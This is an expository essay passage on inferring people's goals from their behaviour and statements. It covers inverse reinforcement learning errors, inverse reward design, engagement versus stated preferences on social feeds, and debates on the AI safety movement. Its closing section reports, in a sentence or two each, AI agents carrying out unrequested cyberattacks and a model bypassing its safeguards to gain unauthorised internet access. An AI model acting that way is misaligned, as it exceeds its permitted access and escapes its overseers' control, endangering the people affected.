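The diner's observer could change her rewards in town and for setting out without changing the behaviour he predicted, which is why a small error in the discount rate matters. If his inferred reward function adds 1,000 to every action in town and subtracts 940 from setting out, the two changes cancel at the rate of 0.94 that he assumes. At her true rate of 0.95, the function overstates the value of going to town by 10. Adding 100,000 and subtracting 94,000 would overstate it by 1,000.

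They also proved that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann one, is robust to small errors in the observed policy itself. For example, someone who values one option 0.01 more than another picks it 50.25% of the time at β = 1. If the observer estimates 49.75%, he infers exactly the opposite preference.

### Two lakes and a reversed preference

A wrong transition function can make even a strong preference appear reversed. Suppose an angler catches one fish each morning, and a trout is worth 100 more to her than a carp. Trout make up 51% of catches in the north lake and 49% in the south lake. The north lake is therefore worth 0.02 × 100 = 2 more to her, and at β = 1 she goes there 88% of the time.

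The observer knows β and sees her choices. He correctly works out that the north lake is worth 2 more to her. But his fishing guide has the two percentages the wrong way round, so he thinks that going north lowers her chance of a trout by 0.02. If x is the value of a trout over a carp, he solves

$$-0.02\,x = 2, \qquad x = -100.$$

He concludes that she prefers carp to trout by exactly as much as she actually prefers trout to carp. The STARC distance is 1, the largest possible, although each of his percentages is off by only two points. The table shows what he would infer from other guides.

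| Trout in the north lake, by his guide | Trout in the south lake, by his guide | Inferred value of a trout over a carp |
|---|---|---|
| 51% (true) | 49% (true) | +100 |
| 50.5% | 49.5% | +200 |
| 50% | 50% | No value fits |
| 49.5% | 50.5% | −200 |
| 49% | 51% | −100 |

A wrong β would be much less serious. If he had an accurate guide but thought β was 0.5, he would infer that a trout is worth 200 more, which is still the right preference.

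A small error matters here because the angler's two options have almost the same effects. If the north lake had 80% trout and the south lake 20%, and his guide gave 78% and 22%, he would overestimate the value of a trout by only 7%. Observers of real campaigns are often closer to the angler's original case, because researchers disagree about whether a tactic helps its cause at all.

The example also shows how Hong and colleagues can bound the error when Skalse and Abate find no bound. Given her actual preference for trout, the observer's model predicts that she will go north 12% of the time, but she goes north 88% of the time. His small error about the lakes causes a large error about her behaviour, and Hong and colleagues' bound depends on the error about behaviour.

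The theorems of Skalse and Abate concern the worst case, so they don't contradict the finding by Chan and colleagues that a roughly correct bias is often good enough. In Chan and colleagues' random environments, only three states had rewards, and the observer knew which three. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad cases. For example, if only a single transition has any reward, assuming the wrong discount rate does no harm. But the observer has to be sure that the true reward is among those he allows. If he assumed that nobody prefers carp, he would correctly reject his conclusion about the angler, but he would be wrong about anyone who does prefer carp.

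### Noise that looks like a stronger or weaker wish

Inferred rewards are most useful if they still hold in a new environment. Earlier work had shown that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to infer such rewards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the environment for each demonstration. The observer first cycles through all the available environments, then picks the one expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

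Their main results assume that the observer knows how noisy the demonstrator is. In their model, she maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions. The bonus shrinks as η, which plays the part of β, grows. Multiplying her objective by η doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \eta\, r(s_h,a_h) - \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\Big].$$

As with β, her behaviour depends only on the product of η and r, so an observer who assumes too low an η will infer too large a reward but still rank outcomes correctly.

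Villin and colleagues report that a wrong η adds an error to the transferred reward in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. This makes sense if an assistant plans with the assumed noise. If the demonstrator's η is 0.5 but is assumed to be 1, the inferred reward is half its true size. An assistant that plans with this reward and η = 1 will make mistakes in the new environment as often as the demonstrator would.

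The rescaling is harmless only if a person's choices are equally noisy in every setting. Suppose a woman steering a robot arm cares equally about speed and about avoiding spills, with a weight of 2 on each. In one kitchen only speed is at stake, and her η is 1. In another only spills are at stake, but the arm is unfamiliar, and her η falls to 0.5. An observer who assumes an η of 1 in both kitchens infers a weight of 2 for speed and 1 for avoiding spills, so his robot will put speed ahead of avoiding spills. Comparing two people carries the same risk, since the one whose choices are less noisy will appear to care more about everything.

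### What a simulated agent lacks

Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because researchers can't assign a real person a bias, and people have many biases at once, some still undiscovered. Researchers could ask people for their reward functions, but those reports may be biased too. If the researchers misjudged how the reports were biased, they would score every method against the wrong reward function without knowing it.

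The simulations do not show how often real people fall into the bad cases. Each simulated agent has one or two biases, which a programmer added by changing a standard formula. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human behaviour differs detectably from data generated by the standard models. Shah and colleagues point out that people may plan differently in different tasks, whereas their simulated agents plan the same way on thousands of grids.

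Giving people a goal, as in the lander game, avoids part of the problem, but only for goals that people are willing to take on for a short time. Even then, a player who is bored or showing off may have other goals.

The programmer also decides what counts as a simulated agent's true reward. Shah and colleagues counted the naive discounter's rewards before discounting as the true ones, as Evans and colleagues did for the diner. A programmer who treated what the diner wants at the doughnut shop as the true preference would have scored the same inferences differently.

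## What stated goals add: a robot designer and the users of a news feed

The programmer of a simulated agent knows its reward function because she wrote it. An engineer also writes a robot's reward function, but it may not match exactly what she wants the robot to do. Stating a goal is an action, like boarding a train or blocking a road, and people can do it badly. An observer should therefore treat the engineer's statement as evidence, and ask how likely she would be to make it under each goal she might have.

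### A designer who forgot about lava

An engineer called Alice is building a robot that has to reach a target quickly. She expects it to cross dirt paths and lawns, so her reward function gives points for reaching the target and subtracts points for crossing grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she includes no penalty for it. If the robot later comes to lava and follows the function literally, it may drive straight in.

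Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this example to introduce a method that infers what a designer wants from the reward function she wrote and the environment she wrote it for. They call the written function a *proxy*. They assume that she is more likely to write a proxy if it makes the robot do well in the training environment, judged by what she really wants:

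$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

w\* stands for the weights in her true reward function, w̃ for the weights she wrote down, and M̃ for the training environment. A path ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and π gives the paths the robot would take under the proxy. This is Boltzmann rationality again, except that the action is now writing a reward function, and β measures how good she is at it.

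Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice minds damage to the grass. If she minds, writing the penalty is worth 2 more to her than leaving it out. If she doesn't, writing it is worth 1 less, because the robot takes a longer route. At β = 1, she writes the penalty 88% of the time if she minds and 27% of the time if she doesn't, so seeing the penalty makes the observer 77% sure that she minds.

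He can't infer from the missing lava penalty whether Alice wants the robot to avoid lava. The training environment had no lava, so a penalty would not have changed what the robot did there, and Alice was equally likely to leave it out whether or not she cared about lava. If he was 90% sure beforehand that she would not want her robot to melt, he should still be 90% sure.

The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. If it considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely, the average is 0, and a robot that plans for the average will take any shortcut through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible reward functions and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. To get the sample with less computation, they work out how the robot would behave in training under the proxy, treat this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times,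 and run ordinary IRL.

The tests used simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In this and other simple versions, the method reliably kept the robot out of the lava. It also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and Alice had fitted her proxy directly to those measurements. All the methods did much worse when she had first trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

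A robot that plans for the worst case avoids a pot of gold as carefully as lava if the designer mentioned neither, a drawback that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Their model also assumes that designers make random errors, not systematic ones, and it requires the observer to know which environment the designer had in mind. In a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the observer also needs to know which proxies the designer could have written and how the robot plans, though the designer may want something that none of those proxies can express.

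The same reading applies to the protester's slogan. She says "no new wells" with her own country's oil industry in mind. If a ban would lead the country to burn imported coal instead, an observer who takes the slogan literally will predict that she still wants the ban, but one who treats it as a good slogan for the debate she was in will realise that he doesn't know whether she does.

### Statements as choices among alternatives

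*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* extends this idea to almost anything people do that might guide a robot. The observer must specify the options a person chose from and a *grounding*, which translates each option into robot behaviour. He then assumes that she chose with Boltzmann noise, and that each option was worth the expected reward of the behaviour it translates into.

| What the person does | What she could have done instead | The behaviour that her choice stands for |
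|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | Left it on | Whatever it had done so far, then standing still |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different one | Any path that fits the instruction |
| Writes a reward function | Written a different one | The paths it produces in training |
| Scolds the robot | Praised it | What she had expected it to do |
| Keeps off a carpet for years | Walked on it | Going round the carpet |

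The things a person could have said instead can matter as much as what they said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" can obey by standing still, but anyone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. An observer can also be wrong about what else the person could have said. Suppose the commuter tells her manager that she wants to arrive as early as possible. If he would have accepted no other answer, she has told him very little about which trains she prefers.

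Some people go further and choose their actions to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches a woman to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, she takes the grass or the pavement equally often when she is just walking to her destination, but always takes the grass when she is teaching the robot. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. That probability rises to 67% if the robot assumes she is just walking, and to 100% if it assumes she is teaching.

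Milli and Dragan ask which assumption is safer when a robot can't tell whether a person is trying to teach it. They call a robot *literal* if it expects no teaching. They prove that the four possible pairs of person and robot always rank in the same order from best to worst.

| The person | The robot | Why this pair does at least as well as the one below it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Expects teaching | This robot responds in the best possible way to a teacher |
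| Teaches | Literal | Teaching a literal robot is at least as good as not teaching it |
| Doesn't teach | Literal | This robot responds in the best possible way to someone who isn't teaching |
| Doesn't teach | Expects teaching | |

So a robot that wrongly expects teaching does no better than one that wrongly expects none, and may do worse.

The researchers then used recorded paths from 60 people on grids with three colours of tile, where each colour was either harmless or took away 2 points. They told some of these people that someone else would learn from their path, and offered them a bonus for every point the learner scored. The robot that expected teaching did badly with people who weren't teaching, as the theorem predicts. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. This was partly because 30% of those people fitted the non-teaching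 model better. But when the researchers simulated this mixture, the robot that expected teaching was still 90% accurate, so the real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

This is a warning against reading too much into what people leave out. If the protester's leaflet doesn't mention oil workers, she may just have run out of space, but an observer who assumes she chose every word to inform him may conclude that she doesn't care about their jobs.

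### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have an enormous amount of data on what users do and relatively little on what users say they want. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, the company only wants to make its users happy, but all it can observe is how long they stay.

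The model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item in the feed gives her reflective side an average value of v, and she gives up W by not doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that she is still interested. Once she has lost interest she gets no more value and would like to leave, but after each item her impulsive side makes her look at another with probability p. Her expected net value and the expected number of items in her session are

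$$\text{value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the value would be negative, her reflective side doesn't open the app. The table shows results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| The feed | p | q | Items per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More compulsive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| More compulsive still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
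| As compulsive as she will tolerate | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more compulsive than that | 0.85 | 0.8 | She stops visiting | 0 |
| More interesting, not compulsive | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A company that measures only how long the user's visits last can't distinguish a feed worth 10 to her from one worth nothing. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive, it will see her use rise steadily until she deletes her account.

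Compulsive content isn't always bad for her, though. If each item is worth 2 + 0.8p, so that the most gripping posts are also somewhat better, she gains most at p = 0.5. But her visits are longest at about p = 0.9, where she looks at 14 items and gains nothing. Like Evans and colleagues with the diner, Kleinberg and colleagues make the normative assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. They suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a company learn which kind of feed it has, and the most obvious way to get that data is to ask users.

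In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users which tweets they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

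Compared with the latest tweets, those the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did. So people's behavior differed from their stated preferences mainly on political tweets, and the difference was modest.

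The researchers also built each person a feed of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that he or she most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because they had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. They had about as much hostility towards the other side as the algorithm's feeds did. People apparently don't mind insults aimed at the other side, and a company that followed their stated wishes might give them a more one-sided feed.

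Milli and colleagues note that their study examined one moment in each person's use of the site, that its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and that rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, later compared the values expressed by posts in the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values those users said they held. They attribute the mismatch they found to tensions in engagement itself. If they are right, the feed partly reflects a conflict between what people value and what they click on, which a company could not remove just by predicting clicks more accurately.

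### How much a statement should count

Someone who rates tweets for a researcher has little reason to lie. Other speakers, including companies that call for slower AI development, gain a great deal from being believed. In those cases, the observer has to consider whether a speaker with different goals would say the same thing.

Suppose he thinks it equally likely that a speaker wants X and that she doesn't. Of those who want X, 90% would say so, and so would 50% of those who don't. If she says she wants X, his probability that she does is

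$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 64\%.$$

If only 5% of those who don't want X would make the statement, his probability rises to 95%. The protester's observer began at 95%, so he must have thought that few opponents of the ban would claim to support it, or have had other reasons to trust her. If 90% of both groups would make the statement, his probability stays at 50%, however passionately she makes it.

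Repeating a statement adds little evidence, because someone who is willing to lie once will usually tell the same lie again. After hearing the weaker statement five times, he should still be close to 64% sure, whereas he would be 95% sure if each repetition were independent evidence. Independence is a better assumption in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which a designer writes a separate proxy for each of several environments. Each proxy is a fresh attempt at a different problem, so her mistakes in one need not recur in the next.

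The more utility people lose by faking a statement, the fewer of them fake it. Suppose people's decisions about whether to speak have Boltzmann noise, with β = 1. The table shows what happens if speaking lowers utility by an extra 3, first for insincere speakers only and then for everyone.

| Extra cost of speaking | Share of sincere people who speak | Share of insincere people who speak | Belief after she speaks | Belief after she stays silent |
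|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 3 for the insincere only | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 3 for everyone | 31% | 5% | 87% | 42% |

Even a sacrifice required of every speaker makes the statement more convincing, but it also keeps most sincere people silent. An observer who demands such a sacrifice as proof will miss many of them, and should not treat silence as strong evidence of insincerity.

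The best tests have a cost that falls mainly on the insincere. A saboteur who gives $500 to an effective lobbying campaign loses the money and also brings the ban closer, whereas a supporter gets something she wants for it. A promise can work in a similar way if a court will enforce it, since it costs little to someone who meant to keep it anyway. Statements that anyone can check are also expensive to fake, as long as the speaker minds being caught. (The bet on next month's poll worked like this, although it tested what the protester believed, not what she wanted.)

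The credibility of a stated goal also depends on who hears it. The commuter has a reason to tell her manager that she wants to be early, but no particular reason to tell a stranger on the platform, so an observer who overhears her tell the stranger should believe it more.

### When the speaker is hiding her aim

A saboteur may lie and also change her behaviour to support the lie. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between an intruder in a computer network and its defender. The intruder may want payment details or access to a machine that controls physical equipment, and only he knows which. Both players see every move, and the defender loses whatever the intruder gains.

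The defender can still use Bayes' rule to update his beliefs about the intruder's aim after each move, but the intruder now picks his policy knowing that the defender is learning from it. Suppose an intruder who isn't hiding anything makes his first move towards his real target 95% of the time. A defender who assumes this and sees a move towards the payment records becomes 95% sure that the records are the target, and moves his guards there. An intruder who wants the control machine can exploit this by starting towards the records. If intruders with either aim would start towards the records equally often, the defender should stay at 50% after seeing that move. Zhang and colleagues cite Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception before the Normandy landings, as a historical example.

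The defender also can't apply Bayes' rule without knowing the intruder's policy, which the intruder has no reason to reveal. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the defender look for the strategy that limits his losses against the most skilful opponent, even if he never learns what that opponent wants. In their simulations of network attacks, this worked better than existing methods that infer several agents' rewards and then treat the results as fixed. Deception also slows the intruder, which helps the defender, because every step towards a false target could have been a step towards the real one.

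Earlier, the protester's observer raised his estimate that she was a supporter from 89% to 98% after she voted for the ban in an open vote. This assumed that a saboteur would vote for it only 12% of the time. If half of all saboteurs would do so to protect their cover, his estimate should rise only to 93%, and if saboteurs would all vote as supporters do, it should stay at 89%.

Treating everyone as a possible saboteur would be a mistake. An observer who assumes that people are hiding their aims will discount honest evidence, so he will need far more of it to correctly infer the goals of someone who simply says what she wants.

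### Asking about what is still unclear

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually need to go back to the designer with questions. A robot that has just seen lava for the first time could ask Alice about lava without asking about grass. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a general rule for robots to ask for whatever kind of feedback should reduce their uncertainty most. In its experiments, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons between two options were better later.

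*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies the idea to people who can't attend to everything at once. Someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from her laptop but forget to show how far it should stay from people. The method sorts the task's features into three groups. It keeps what the robot learned about features the teacher handled consistently, such as the laptop. It discards what the robot learned about features she neglected, and it assumes that irrelevant ones, such as an apple on the table, hardly matter.

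The robot then shows her two paths that differ in how close they come to people, explains that it is unsure about this difference, and asks which path she prefers. In simulations with few questions, starting from these corrected beliefs improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method. In a study with real users, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped the robot infer what people wanted, and combining them helped more.

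A social media company could likewise ask users about political posts, where their clicks and their stated wishes disagree most, instead of asking whether they enjoy the site. But a person who has been told what to think about may ignore everything else when she answers, as the model used by Merker and colleagues assumes. The robot would then learn that she would like it to keep its distance from people, but not that she would accept a closer pass to save the laptop.

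### Whether preferences are the right thing to infer

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to the whole approach because it treats preferences as basic, whether to explain what people value, to find out what they value, or to set the standard that AI systems should meet. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, and form many of them while using a system. Measuring how well a system satisfies preferences therefore doesn't show whether it has respected its users or changed them into people who are easier to satisfy.

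A news feed could change what its users want. Suppose a woman dislikes angry political posts in January but comes to enjoy them by December because the feed kept showing them to her. A company that checks her ratings in December will find that it is giving her what she wants.

One reply is that a richer account of values doesn't remove the need for inference. Someone who wants to serve a user's considered values, or the kind of person she hopes to be, still has to learn about them from what she does and says. False beliefs, temptation and bad planning still distort that evidence. A reward function can also include her wish not to become an angrier person. An observer who leaves this out has misspecified her reward, just as he did when he left out the expressive protester's wish to make a stand.

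This answers the complaint that preferences are too simple, but it doesn't deal with preferences that change. The company could ask her in January whether she would want a feed to change her like this, and she might well say no. If it asks again in December, she may say she is glad the feed changed her. Both answers could be sincere, and someone would still have to decide which one the company should follow.

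## The AI safety movement and the companies that ask for a slower pace

Movements and companies also state goals, but their members may want different things. The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers and writers who have argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could be disastrous if developers are careless. Critics say the movement has set back its own goals. Some people who heard its warnings went on to found the companies now racing to build advanced AI. If the warnings helped start that race, they were counterproductive on a very large scale. In 2026, two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, asked for a slower pace while continuing to develop more capable models.

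### Did the warnings start the race?

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI) than anyone else. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn at length about advanced AI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping the AI company DeepMind find funding, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

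Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more mixed history in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He was a biologist who joined AI in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that it would speed up medical research. By 2016 he was working on its risks. He later helped start Anthropic, which grew out of his theory that a careful company could make the whole industry safer.

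Both accounts come from people with something to gain. The head of an AI company benefits from saying that a well-known critic helped to start it, and a company with a reputation for safety benefits from saying that it was founded for safety reasons. Even if both accounts are accurate, they don't show that the race would have been slower without the warnings, because the progress that attracted Amodei would have attracted other people too.

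A movement can also persuade most of its audience and still do harm. Suppose 100 capable people hear a warning about AI. Ninety-five heed it, and each lowers the risk of disaster by one unit. The other five mainly hear that AI will be enormously powerful, and they start companies that each raise the risk by 20 units. The warning has raised the total risk by 5 units. Like the mistaken protester, the advocates would have been wrong about the effects of their actions. An observer who assumed that they foresaw the result would have to conclude that they wanted a race, which hardly anyone believes.

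Amodei also complains about tone. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, and that a backlash was clearly inevitable. This fits the experiments in which extreme protests made protesters unpopular, but it is his impression, and as the head of an AI company he isn't neutral.

### Three kinds of pessimization

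In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used the word *pessimization* for achieving the opposite of one's goal. He describes three kinds.

*Direct pessimization* is when an opponent deliberately does whatever harms you most, out of revenge or cruelty, or to make a threat credible. Locking up a burglar so that his suffering will deter others counts, but locking him up to keep him out of people's houses doesn't, because his suffering is then a side effect.

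*Indirect pessimization* is when your ideas or tools help other people bring about what you were trying to prevent. A scientist who campaigns against a dangerous kind of microbe may give someone the idea of making it, and a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. If campaigners say that universities make people more progressive, conservatives have a new reason to cut university budgets. Ngo counts the early warnings about AI as another example. He argues that because the advocates had few practical proposals, much of the concern they aroused led people to found AI companies. He also suspects that tests for dangerous abilities in AI will help companies build those abilities.

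Ngo gives two main causes of *perverse pessimization*, in which a group sabotages its own stated goal. The first is fear of success. Members may owe their standing, friends and jobs to the problem they are fighting, and if an outsider solves it, they have to admit that their own approach wasn't working. The second is that members can show power by openly breaking the group's rules, which weaker members wouldn't dare to do. Once enough powerful people do this, objecting becomes risky.

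| Kind | What the group wants | What an observer has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What it says it wants | An opponent who wants the reverse |
| Indirect | What it says it wants | Reactions by other people that the group didn't foresee |
| Perverse | Different things for different members | Each member's own motives, and how the group decides |

Ngo adds that fear makes indirect pessimization hard to notice. People who are afraid of failing feel an urgent need to act and avoid thinking about how the action could make things worse, so they may keep making a mistake that a calmer group would have caught.

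### The reply that these are ordinary failures

*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that this needs no special concept because three simpler explanations cover most cases. Activists may just lose, and because they work close to the people who make the problem worse, they look responsible for it from the outside. They may also be wrong, in a field where one large mistake can undo a great deal of good work. In the case of AI, they underestimated how many listeners would hear that AI was huge but not that it was a threat. Or opportunists may exploit their cause. People who have never thought about the environment raise environmental objections when someone plans to build next door, and some businessmen used talk of AI safety to raise money.

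The reply also objects that Ngo compares real movements with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes. For illustration, suppose the risk of disaster is 20% with the existing movement, but would have been 10% with a faultless one and 25% with whoever would otherwise have taken its place. The real movement then doubled the risk relative to the faultless one but cut it by a fifth relative to its likely replacement. According to the reply, the AI safety movement did well compared with its likely replacement, since the people in its place would have been optimists who barely noticed the danger. That is plausible, but nobody can check who would have taken the movement's place.

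Many mistakes are also hard to avoid. Suppose environmentalists want to stop an oil refinery on a wetland. They could ally with people who care about carbon, wildlife or how the countryside looks, with neighbours who dislike noise, or with people who hate big companies. They don't know how many of these allies they need. The people who care how the countryside looks may later oppose a solar farm that the environmentalists want, but without them the environmentalists may be unable to protect a moor from farmers.

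Ngo answered in the comments. He agreed that people could use the word to demoralise anyone who tries something and fails, and said it shouldn't be a direct guide to action. He would rather people urged each other to be virtuous than accused each other of pessimizing. But he thought the separate failures might share mechanisms, and said that if he couldn't identify these more precisely, that would count against the concept. The reply's author then partly agreed, accepting that small errors do unusual damage when a group has many adversaries and that they might have a common remedy.

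Another commenter granted that some errors push beliefs consistently away from the truth, but thought that this bias is seldom stronger than the tendency of beliefs to move toward the truth. On this view, most movements that backfired were unlucky. For an observer, the choice is between random error and a reversed belief, which lead to different predictions about what the movement does next. The reply is convincing on indirect pessimization, which is largely a new name for being wrong about effects. It applies less well to the perverse kind, in which some members do have a reason to fail.

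### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

People who suspect a group of wanting to fail often quote the management consultant Stafford Beer, who said that the purpose of a system is what it does. In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan with counterexamples. The purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients isn't to cure only two-thirds. The New York bus system emits a lot of carbon dioxide, but nobody runs it for that reason. Taken literally, the slogan implies that nobody ever makes a mistake, as does the greedy pair from the button machine.

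In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander discusses a narrower claim that his readers defended. They said that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, people should consider whether it has a hidden purpose at which it succeeds. Alexander agrees, but he objects that the slogan makes a hidden purpose sound like the only explanation, when the problem may be hard, special interests may have interfered, or both.

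He also suggests comparing what each supposed purpose predicts. If the hospital were offered a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, it would eventually adopt it. If cure rates were heading for 70%, the hospital would fire anyone who proposed bringing them back to 66% by getting a good doctor to start drinking again. An agency can fail constantly and still pass this kind of test. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme, but assuming that it is trying to do so lets us predict that it will question staff and intercept messages.

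One reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed asking whether the system would happily switch to a way of doing the same good without the harm. Offering the protester a march that was as satisfying as a blockade but helped the cause was a test of this kind.

Another reader argued that people who know a system's results and keep it going have accepted those results. He cited a joke about a man who lets his cats outdoors and gets a new one from the shelter each time coyotes eat the last. The argument works for the man because he knows what happens to the cats and could keep the next one indoors. The hospital's staff also know its results, but they have no way to cure everybody. Members of the AI safety movement, like the protester, never see what would have happened without their efforts, so their persistence is weak evidence of what they want.

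Some readers went further and claimed that any organisation set up to solve a problem develops an interest in prolonging it. Alexander responds by asking whether a city would have fewer fires if it abolished its fire department. His question is a good answer to the claim that such organisations do more harm than good. It doesn't rule out the milder possibility, which Ngo also has in mind, that some of them would resist a solution that put them out of work.

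### Groups with no single reward function

Alexander sees a problem with Sargeant's test. If a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the board, the donors and the junior staff would all choose to stop paying, but the chief executive wouldn't. If the charity's actions are a compromise among these people, it is unclear what the charity itself wants.

He describes a similar conflict over homelessness in San Francisco. Some groups there try to build shelters, while others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does roughly what it says it does, and their efforts partly cancel out. An observer who treated the groups as one agent might conclude that this agent wants people to stay homeless, although none of the groups wants that.

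One reward function can sometimes describe a group. If the charity always gave the poor three times as much weight as the chief executive's salary, an observer could treat the weighted sum of the two as the charity's goal. The function would stop fitting if a new board changed the weights.

A group that votes may have no such function. Suppose an AI company has three equally large factions that disagree about what to do with a new model.

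| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales staff | Release it now | Release it to a few customers | Delay it |
| Cautious researchers | Release it to a few customers | Delay it | Release it now |
| Opponents of privileged access | Delay it | Release it now | Release it to a few customers |

The company prefers a full release to a limited one, a limited release to a delay, and a delay to a full release, each by two factions to one. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because a full release would have to score both higher and lower than a delay. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. The outcome depends on which two options the company compares first. If it first compares a full release with a limited one and then compares the winner with a delay, it chooses the delay. If it starts with the limited release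 and the delay, it chooses the full release.

A Boltzmann observer who saw all three votes equally often would assign the options equal value because each wins one comparison and loses another. The observer would conclude that the company didn't care what happened to the model, although everyone at the company has a firm opinion.

Real AI companies also have internal disagreements. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a report that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. The question of what Anthropic wants may therefore have no single answer, but an observer can still ask which of two policies the company would choose under its present leaders and procedures.

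### What Anthropic and OpenAI said and did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company expects of itself as its models become more capable. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

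During the summer, development seemed to slow anyway. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation in August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He pointed out that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei also said that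 pacing does not mean halting model training, and ten days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, Reuters reported.

Altman agreed with Amodei's call almost at once. Later in September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying the pause had a "real competitive cost".

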